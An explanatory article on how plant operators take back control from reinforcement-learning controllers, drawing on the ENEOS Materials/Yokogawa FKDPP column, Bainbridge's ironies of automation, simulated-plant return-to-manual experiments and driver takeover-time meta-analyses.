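# Taking back control of a plant from a learned optimizer

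## Learned optimizers in plants and why taking over from them is hard

A learned optimizer is a controller whose rule for setting valves or setpoints is learned from data or simulation rather than derived from an engineer's equations. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its rule to score better. Some chemical and gas plants now run part of their process this way. Operators stay in the control room as the fallback. If the controller misbehaves, an operator switches it off and runs the unit, which is called a takeover. Whether a takeover works depends partly on the operator and partly on the state in which the controller has left the plant.

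### From the single loop to the optimizer

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. At the bottom of a tall vessel, a heat exchanger called the reboiler, usually fed with steam, boils the liquid. The vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser at the top, which turns it back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest runs back down the column as reflux. The operator can set the steam flow, the reflux and the rates at which products leave, which are called the manipulated variables. The controlled variables are the ones the operator cares about, such as the liquid level at the bottom, the temperatures and the purity of the product. Some variables also have limits, called constraints, that the plant must not cross. For example, vapour must not rise so fast that it holds the liquid up on the trays, which is called flooding.

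The lowest layer of automation, regulatory control, consists of single loops. Each loop holds one measurement at a setpoint by moving one valve. Most use a PID controller, which adds up three terms:

output = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here e is the error, the difference between setpoint and measurement, and the K's are constants that an engineer tunes. The three terms respond to the error's present value, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. An operator can follow this behavior, such as a valve opening when the level is high.

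Advanced process control (APC) sits above the PID loops. More steam changes the column's temperatures, level and purity all at once, so loops that each control one variable can work against one another. APC uses a mathematical model of the column to predict these joint effects and sends setpoints to the PID loops. According to a joint press release from the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR (Yokogawa, 2022), PID handles several simultaneous disturbances and frequent changes of target poorly, while APC has trouble with rapid vaporization, large changes in feed composition and changes in the machinery. Above APC, an economic layer chooses setpoints based on cost and demand. Operators monitor and run all of these layers through the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's network of control computers and screens. Interlocks and emergency shutdown systems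 protect the plant alongside the DCS.

A learned optimizer can enter at any of these layers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes learned programs that tune PID loops. It also describes a design in which a learned agent sets an economic schedule while a conventional model-based controller below it enforces the constraints. The difficulty of a takeover depends on what the optimizer writes. If it writes setpoints, the loops below it keep working when it is switched off, so the operator takes over a plant that is still under control. If it writes valve positions, switching it off can leave the valves where they were with nothing correcting them, unless engineers have arranged a substitute. Yokogawa also lists a milder form, in which the program only proposes setpoints and a person decides.

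In their survey, Bloor and colleagues describe the optimizer's task mathematically. At each time step t, the controller reads the state x_t (temperatures, concentrations) and sets the controls u_t (a coolant flow, a valve position). Training searches for the policy, the rule for choosing u_t from x_t, that minimizes the expected sum of costs φ(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) under two conditions. The controls must stay within what the equipment allows, and the state must stay inside its permitted set X_t with probability at least 1 − δ_t. Bloor and colleagues warn that common methods for learning under constraints satisfy them only on average, which is typically not enough for an engineering system.

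This problem does not include the operator. A state that the policy can hold but a person cannot carries no extra penalty unless somebody writes that difference into φ or X_t.

### Why profit usually lies at a constraint

Steam costs money, and a customer who ordered 99.5% purity pays nothing more for 99.9%, so the cheapest way to run the column is to boil just hard enough to meet the specification. If the plant can sell all it makes, it also pays to increase the feed until the column is about to flood or the condenser can take no more heat. In both cases, profit keeps rising until the plant reaches a constraint. When profit and limits are all linear and there are two manipulated variables, a best point provably lies at a corner where two limits meet. There are exceptions, such as a reactor where raising the temperature may make more product up to a point and then more by-product, so the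 best temperature lies somewhere in the middle.

No controller holds a variable exactly, so a plant keeps some distance, called the back-off, between its target and the limit. Suppose the column floods when the pressure drop across it reaches 100 units, and under manual control the pressure drop varies with a standard deviation of 2. A back-off of three standard deviations puts the target at 94. A controller that cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 can run at 98.5 with the same statistical margin, and the plant earns more money at the higher target. Yokogawa likewise attributes the value of APC to smaller deviations, which let a plant run closer to the limits of its performance.

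If the operator takes over at 98.5 and controls the column as well as they ever did, with a standard deviation of 2, they are three quarters of a standard deviation from flooding. Their skill has not declined, but the optimizer has used the margin that once covered ordinary human control to increase production.

### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

The common worry that an optimizer will take a plant somewhere unfamiliar covers three different situations, which call for different remedies.

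When a column is running close to a limit, even an operator who has seen all the readings before and knows what each valve does has little margin for error. Moving the column away from the limit before the operator takes over restores most of that margin.

The operating point can also lie outside any range that the present operators have run by hand. For example, the optimizer may find that the column works well at a lower pressure and with much less reflux than anyone has tried. The operators' rules of thumb, such as how much steam it takes to raise the temperature by one degree, come from operating points they have held themselves. Elsewhere, even far from any limit, a rule may be wrong about the size of an effect, and occasionally even its direction. The operators then need practice at the new conditions, or the optimizer needs to stay out of them.

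Some operating points are stable only while the controller makes fast, coordinated moves. For example, two valves may both affect the level in a column, and each correction with one upsets the other, so the controller adjusts both every few seconds. The averages on the screen can still look normal. An operator may know the operating point well and be unable to keep the column there by hand. More margin helps only a little. The operator needs a simpler automatic controller to fall back on, or a more stable operating point to move to before taking over.

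Engineers can try to calculate separately whether a given person or controller can bring the plant back from a given state.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The case with the most published detail comes from Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene for synthetic rubber. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that they tried and failed to automate two valves on one column with the DCS and with APC. Rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature kept disturbing the column. So operators moved the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam.

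In August 2020 the plant, which then belonged to JSR, began a government-subsidized trial with Yokogawa. The trial used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learned on a simulator of the column. Engineers then checked the resulting model against live data and past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain a behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they retrained the model. For the next six months the model only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and typed into the DCS if they accepted them.

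The model moved the valves itself only after this, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During those 35 days, operators never took over manually and the plant made no off-spec product. Rules limited the model's actions, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop it and go back to conventional operation. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, before the companies announced formal adoption in March 2023. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems.

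The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa (2023) defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the column uses. These are the companies' own numbers, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Yokogawa's accounts also don't make clear how much rework the model needed. The 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model stayed usable after plant modifications at a shutdown, while the interview with plant staff mentions a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown, though the two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

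The case is weaker evidence about takeovers than it looks, because the operators already knew this regime from running the two valves themselves. One of the staff told Yokogawa, "We can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation," and for these valves normal operation meant a person adjusting them. In early 2022, going back meant returning to work they had done all along. The AI had mostly changed how the valves were controlled. In the same interview, staff explained that FKDPP can operate both valves at the same time, which a human cannot, and that it sometimes makes moves no human would think of. The companies' accounts do not report how far the steam saving shifted the column from the conditions that operators used to hold.

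A run without a manual takeover also provides no data on how long a takeover takes or its error rate, and no example of a bad one. It is some evidence of how often a takeover might be needed, but weaker than 840 hours may suggest. If the need arises at a constant rate, seeing none in 840 hours rules out (at 95% confidence) only rates above about 3 per 840 hours, or one every twelve days. If "no model-related problems" in the four years since then means that nobody had to stop the controller, the bound would be far lower. But the operators' last regular practice with the valves would then also be four years ago, unless the plant has arranged some.

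According to one anecdote, operators called a member of staff several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They evidently left it on, since the run finished without a takeover. Understandably, they seem to have had trouble telling a clever move from a faulty one, and they were unsure whether the decision was theirs. A plant can decide in advance who may stop the optimizer and what signs would justify it.

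### Later deployments

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP agents now control acid gas removal, the step that washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and a significant drop in manual intervention by operators, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, after training and checking them on a simulator. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the simulator work covered the agents' behaviour at boundaries, and the plant's interlocks stayed intact. Yokogawa's release doesn't mention a fallback controller, how long an operator would need to take over, or takeover drills. Taking over from several coordinated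 agents on one unit should be harder than taking over two valves on a column, since an operator who stops one agent has to know what the others will do next. The drop in manual intervention also gives operators less practice at controlling the unit themselves.

At Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of C4 chemicals (hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms), models built on more than a million pre-calculated simulations recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl and Antwerp. Operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use on one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after an operator dashboard was introduced. Taking over from the models is hardly an issue while a person makes every change, but it will become one once Evonik finishes developing the automated transfer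 of results to the control system.

Plants can now order learned control with their control system. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new version of CENTUM, its DCS, with AI functions as standard, according to its announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary on the French news site Le Fil IA, adds that the learned model runs as a block inside the field controller and that the operator follows it from the usual station like a PID loop. The site's summaries are machine-written and published without human review. If this one is right, the familiar screen should help with the mechanics of switching. It could also mislead operators, who can guess a PID loop's next move because it follows one error with one valve, whereas a learned block may weigh a dozen measurements and be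 harder to predict.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that successful automation of process plants can itself make it harder for operators to take over. She was writing about automation that followed explicit rules. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge claimed that only someone who is already controlling the plant can do that job well.

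Manual skill is the first thing operators lose when they stop controlling a plant by hand. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Knowing how far to move a valve and when is a skill that fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such a veteran can no longer anticipate the plant's response and has to wait for it. If the response looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the valve. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people are better at recalling what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators,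 whom the next generation could not replace. The Yokkaichi column had former manual operators in 2022.

The operator also lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Someone who controls a plant by hand is constantly predicting what it will do and partly deciding how to respond. They may know, for example, that one temperature is drifting up and that a tank will need attention in twenty minutes. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act on an alarm immediately doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

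Good control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose dirt slowly coats the tubes of the column's reboiler, so that each kilogram of steam delivers less heat to the liquid. The controller opens the steam valve a little further every day, and the temperatures and the level stay on target. Nothing on the main display changes until the valve is fully open. Then the column starts to drift, and the operator has to take over with no steam in reserve. Bainbridge recommended that the automation also watch for unusual movements of its variables, and that automatic systems fail obviously. Any good controller hides faults like this, including a PID loop, but a learned optimizer that controls several valves can presumably spread the compensation across all of them, so that no single valve position looks unusual.

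Finally, she argued that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so alarms have to detect the problems. A more serious problem is that the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria. No human can check such decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and it is unclear what that judgement is worth if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She proposed that the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. An FKDPP model that makes moves no human would think of is far from meeting that condition.

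It is unclear how far Bainbridge's argument carries over to learned optimizers. She supported it with studies of operators and pilots from the preceding years, but gave no figure for how much worse a takeover becomes. Researchers have since measured some of this in simulated plants. Staff at Yokkaichi said that they pick up new know-how by watching what FKDPP does with the valves, which is evidence against her argument. She would probably have doubted their claim, since she held that knowledge of a process develops only through using that knowledge and seeing the results. Four years of watching probably doesn't count as use in that sense, though six months of typing in a model's recommendations may.

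How much this matters depends on whether the plant can be shut down and how quickly a failure develops. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge would have the plant shut down automatically, so the operator's rusty skills would no longer be a safety problem. The hard cases are processes where shutdown is too complex or too expensive, such as her example of an aircraft in flight. A person or an automatic system must then stabilize the process, and which of them can do it depends on how much time there is. If the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can respond manually. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work. She concluded that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

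A highly practised operator can sometimes gain time by using drilled responses. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of how the system fails to be sure that the drills cover every kind of failure. An engineer can come close to listing all the ways a PID loop can fail, but it is much harder to know when such a list is complete for a policy that a program learned by trial and error.

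## How well operators return to manual control: experiments in simulated plants

Psychologists have measured some of what Bainbridge predicted. They let people run a simulated plant with automation, then switch the automation off or make it fail, and measure "return-to-manual performance", which is how well people control the plant by themselves. In most of these experiments, people did worse after using automation that acted for them than after using automation that only advised them. However, the differences are often modest, most of the participants were students, and researchers who tested licensed nuclear crews found no such effect.

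### What people lose when automation acts for them

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the student has to identify which of nine faults occurred and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student controls the affected part of the system by hand.

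A control group of 14 students did all this without help. Three other groups, also of 14, each had a different aid. One aid only named the fault. Another also listed the actions for the student to carry out. The most automated aid carried out the actions itself, once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with at least six faults in each. The first and last blocks were manual for all groups, and the aids were available in the middle three. Comparing the first block with the last shows how two hours with an aid affected a group's manual performance.

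The aids helped while they were available, and the most automated one helped most. During faults, oxygen strayed from its target range for an average of 103 seconds when students used the most automated aid, compared with 143 seconds with the diagnosis alone and 138 with the list of actions.

In the last block, all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first and did so faster, probably because they had practised. Students whose aid had left the actions to them controlled the oxygen by hand considerably better than in the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. To test this difference, Manzey and colleagues pooled the two groups whose aids were less automated and compared them with the third. The difference was statistically significant (p < .05), but they describe the evidence as weak.

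Missing practice explains most of this, although it looks like a skill fading. In the middle three blocks, the students with less automated aids stabilized the plant by hand through about eighteen more faults and got better at it, while the group whose aid stabilized the plant for them stayed at the same level. Two hours is also too short to show what happens when an experienced operator leaves a skill unused for years, as the operators at Yokkaichi may have done. If the result carries over to real plants, though, refresher training should give priority to moving the valves, since even students with the most automated aid could still diagnose faults.

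An earlier experiment with essentially the same task may support the opposite conclusion. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the automation failed completely, people who had worked with the more automated aid did better. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses.

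The veto may explain this. It came with a fixed waiting time that the operator could not shorten, so the operator gained nothing by hurrying and had some time to look around. Manzey's students could save time by confirming at once, and those with the most automated aid did so. They took 21 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with 28 seconds or more in the other two groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues warn that the difference in time pressure and strong practice effects make the 2002 result hard to interpret. Later in the same paper, they call its return-to-manual results comparable to their own, so it is unclear how much the two experiments disagree. A learned optimizer that moves valves continuously requires no confirmation and leaves no time for a veto, so its operator has neither of these reasons to check each move.

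### Whether more automation makes the takeover worse

The general claim is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Operators also become less aware of what the system is doing.

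Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote, covering 18 studies, including Manzey's. Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by performance, treating two conditions as tied in performance unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from +1 (more automation always goes with better performance) to −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance). The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies) and −0.34 for return-to-manual performance (nine studies).

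These figures support the direction of the effect but don't show how many seconds or errors it adds. The researchers also found that the harm was greatest when automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action, with an average of −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. A controller that sets valve positions is choosing the action, so it falls in the more harmful category. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group, so it is much less certain than it looks.

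*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes the most useful experiment for an estimate in seconds, which comes from Idaho National Laboratory. Its simulated plant heats water and mixes it with an invented chemical for two customers. The operator has to keep seven quantities in range: four tank levels, a temperature and two concentrations. Sixteen employees of the laboratory took part, four of whom had experience as process operators. Each first had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then came back for four sessions, and in each session they spent 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation.

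At the manual level, participants did everything themselves. At the intermediate level, the program proposed a correction whenever a quantity was about to leave its range, and they could accept or ignore it. At the adaptable level, they chose which sections of the plant to hand over to the automation. At the automatic level, the program ran the whole plant while they watched. Each 20-minute run included two faults that the automation could not handle. For example, a pump might begin to lose flow without any message on the screen. The participant had to notice this, switch the pump to manual if it was on automatic, and correct the flow.

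The table shows for how many seconds, on average, at least one quantity was out of range during three one-minute periods.

| Level of automation | Minute before a customer's order changes | First minute of the new order | First minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

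The ranking of the levels for routine work reverses completely for faults. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that the adaptable level would work well for both, because people chose what to delegate, but it worked well only for routine work.

On these averages, full automation would still keep the plant in range for longer unless faults occurred in more than about a third of all minutes. It reduces time out of range by almost 6 seconds in an ordinary minute and increases it by about 11 seconds in the minute after a fault. But this calculation excludes everything after that first minute and assumes that all seconds out of range are equally harmful. For a column close to flooding, a long excursion during a fault can be far worse than many brief ones in routine operation.

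The Idaho averages come without significance tests, and the participants varied widely. In the minute after a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst 35. Safety shutdowns in that minute were about twice as common at the automatic level as at the manual one (0.13 against 0.06 per fault), but one participant had 23 of them, perhaps around half of the total. Although the participants had already passed a competence test, they improved a lot with practice. Across all levels, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, a drop nearly two thirds as large as the gap between the manual and automatic levels.

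Critics of the lumberjack effect object that most of the evidence comes from simple tasks and inexperienced participants. In 14 of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis, the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures with different degrees of automation, using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the plant. More automation made the crews more aware of the situation, contrary to the prediction, and had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they handled a failure. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that general models of this kind predicted performance poorly in twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

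Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment did not test their claim. The automation was a computerized system that helped crews work through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve in the relief system did not close, but the computerized system kept working properly. We shouldn't expect better support for handling faults to make people worse at handling them. A proper test would have removed the support or made it give wrong instructions. They add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.

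They also dispute the finding about awareness. The questions tested whether operators knew which readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the crews rated how far the automation had put them out of the loop, their ratings did follow the predicted trend.

The reply's distinction between failure scenarios is convincing, and it matters for a learned optimizer. If a pump breaks while the optimizer is still controlling the rest of the unit well, the nuclear result is relevant, and more automation may do no harm. If the operators have to switch the optimizer off because it is misbehaving, they lose its support when they need it, which the nuclear crews never faced. However, Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how far their effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces. Trained crews with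 procedures and colleagues to consult may cope much better than a student alone at a screen.

### Noticing the problem and catching up

Operators have to realize that they should take over before they can do so. In the fourth block of Manzey's experiment, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for one additional fault. The researchers had told the students that the aids were not perfect and warned them to check every diagnosis, but between 36% and 50% of the students in each group with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the aids. In the control group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

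Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so carelessness explains only part of the problem. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no more time than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it looked at the numbers without taking them in. Plant managers therefore can't conclude from logs that an operator who opened the right trends has checked the optimizer. The students had an easier task than operators of a learned optimizer, because the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

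Someone who responds to an alarm still has to work out what has happened. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, measured how long this takes with a simulated ship that automatically holds its position with thrusters. They asked 22 students to watch nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. In half of the runs, the students left for about two minutes to do an unrelated task. When an alarm sounded, they assessed the readings and chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

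Students took 14.7 seconds to choose correctly when they had been watching throughout, and 25.1 seconds after an interruption. Without help, they chose correctly in 58% of cases after an interruption, compared with 80% when they had been watching throughout. Arrows marking which readings had changed raised the 58% to 78%, but saved only about 2.5 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues think the arrows saved so little time because they showed what had changed but didn't remind students what they had been doing.

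These times end when a student clicks on a response, and nobody had to steer the ship, so the times are a lower bound on takeover time even for this simple task. A two-minute interruption added ten seconds to the response time when students had nine readings and a table of rules at hand. A control room has many more readings, and an operator may not have thought for hours about a column that has been running steadily.

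If researchers could predict when an operator will be slow to respond, a plant could give that operator more to do before anything fails. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) describes an attempt to make such predictions in simulated air traffic control. Automation detected and resolved most conflicts between aircraft, and participants had to step in when it missed one. They periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation. Among people whose trust was average or high, a rise in trust above their own usual level predicted a slower response to the next missed conflict. Workload did not predict performance. Among people who were less tired than average, a slight increase in fatigue oddly went with better performance.

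Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up with the same kind of task, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They compared two degrees of automation and asked participants how engaged they felt. People who had worked with less automation were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, which is again consistent with the lumberjack effect.

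The finding about trust is a concern for plants because operators have good reason to trust a controller that has run for years without trouble. But the experiment measured changes in trust over a short period, and a missed conflict is a distinct event with a clear remedy, so the result may not predict how quickly an operator reacts to a column that drifts over half an hour.

### The condition of the plant at the takeover

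In every plant and ship experiment for which researchers describe the starting conditions in detail, people took over a system in a state that their training had prepared them for. Manzey's students had practised with every type of fault, and the simulated life-support system kept its variables at the usual targets until a fault occurred. Van der Kleij's students had rules that gave a response for any combination of readings. In the Idaho plant, a fault could begin only while all seven quantities were in range, because the researchers did not want to overwhelm someone who was already struggling.

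None of these experiments starts from an operating point that an optimizer chose. They test people who have had less practice or paid less attention, in a plant that is otherwise familiar and has its normal margins. They do not cover a column close to flooding, or one at conditions its operators have never run by hand. Reduced practice or attention and a difficult operating point probably make each other worse. A ten-second delay while the operator catches up did little harm with normal margins but could be too long near a limit.

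The Idaho experiment comes closest to this problem, by accident. Participants had learned to adjust the pump speeds until the plant settled into a steady state. The automation instead started and stopped the pumps repeatedly and let the concentrations swing within their permitted range. Participants rated the automatic level as the most variable of the four. When a fault forced them to step in at that level, they may have taken over while the concentrations were still changing, with pump settings they would not have chosen.

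This could account for some of the 16.7 seconds. The experiment can't separate it from the effect of having only watched, because participants at the automatic level had both disadvantages. Researchers could separate the two by swapping the starting conditions, so that people who have been controlling the plant by hand take over the swinging tanks and people who have only been watching take over steady ones. The same design would work with an operating point chosen by a learned optimizer.

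## How long drivers take to resume control, and what that says about plants

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car steers, brakes and monitors the road while the driver reads or watches a film. When the car meets something it can't handle, such as missing lane markings or a crash ahead, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message, and the driver has to start driving. On average, drivers touch the controls in under three seconds. That figure is of little use for plants, but some findings about slow takeovers, and about what happens after the first touch, probably apply there too.

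### From the warning to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h and beeps when it is seven seconds away from a crashed vehicle. Those seven seconds are the time budget. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, puts down a phone, takes the wheel and steers or brakes. Most researchers time the driver only up to this first input, which they often define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. The driver still has to finish braking or change lanes in the time that remains.

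*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies supplied 520 mean or median takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Each of the 520 times is an average for a group of drivers, so individual drivers differed even more.

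The table shows how much the mean takeover time changed, on average, when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
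| A takeover that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each rest on five or fewer studies. A newer meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), also found that drivers take over more slowly when a task occupies their eyes and mind, and slower still when it also occupies their hands.

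Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, largely because they don't need to hurry. They check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they start to steer. A slow takeover therefore doesn't prove that the driver was unable to respond faster. Several of the studies also found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast takeover doesn't prove that the driver coped well.

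The effect of practice suggests that the overall average underestimates how long drivers take when they are really surprised. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. On the other hand, people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the average was only 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers.

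### Why the average is a poor design figure

Takeover times are right-skewed because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit on how long someone can take. Most people are fairly quick and a few are very slow, which pulls the mean above the median. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median.

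As a rough calculation, if individual times follow a lognormal distribution (a common model for skewed data) with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, half of all drivers respond within 2.4 seconds. However, one in twenty takes more than 5.3 seconds, one in a hundred more than 7.4 and one in a thousand more than 10.7. A time budget equal to the mean would run out before about 40% of drivers had touched the controls.

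These figures are only an illustration, because the 2.72-second average combines very different situations. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use their data to set a general safe time budget. They also point out that the average excludes drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time. Accidents may come from exactly these drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep.

Across 397 experimental conditions, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time correlated at 0.82, so conditions that slow drivers on average also tend to make their takeover times more variable. If a distracting task doubles the mean, a designer who adds the old safety margin to the new mean will probably leave more drivers without enough time than before.

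### How much time to give the driver

Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles to find out what makes a time budget sufficient. They propose this formula:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after the first input, and it covers errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues compared studies that recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. So more than two thirds of a typical recommended budget comes after the point at which most researchers stop timing.

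Takeover time depends on the budget, but this complication matters little in cars, at least for moderate budgets. In one experiment in the review, drivers with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took on average 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds to respond. Adding twelve seconds to the budget lengthened the response by only about one second, so most of the extra time went into the buffer.

Liang and colleagues also propose that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. With far too long, they may take the request for a false alarm, and the handover becomes inefficient and annoying. The curve has no numbers yet, but they expect it to fall more gently than it rises, with safety leveling off at long budgets while comfort and efficiency slowly decline. In one of the studies they cite, older drivers preferred 45 seconds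 to 15. A budget that is too short therefore looks worse than one that is too long, provided that drivers take the early warning seriously.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to work out how long the buffer should be. In a simulator, 57 people each took back control nine times, at 100 km/h with a collision seven seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task done beforehand. Nobody crashed. Participants who had five or six seconds left after their first input braked and steered more gently than those with little time left, and felt less at risk. The researchers suggest adding 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

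However, the budget was always seven seconds, so a participant with five or six seconds left had responded within one or two. Quick participants may be better drivers, or may have had an easier scenario. The experiment doesn't show that slow drivers would do as well if the car warned them earlier, and no participant drove with an adaptive budget. The participants' own preferences are more informative. They generally wanted more than seven seconds, although all of them had avoided the collision.

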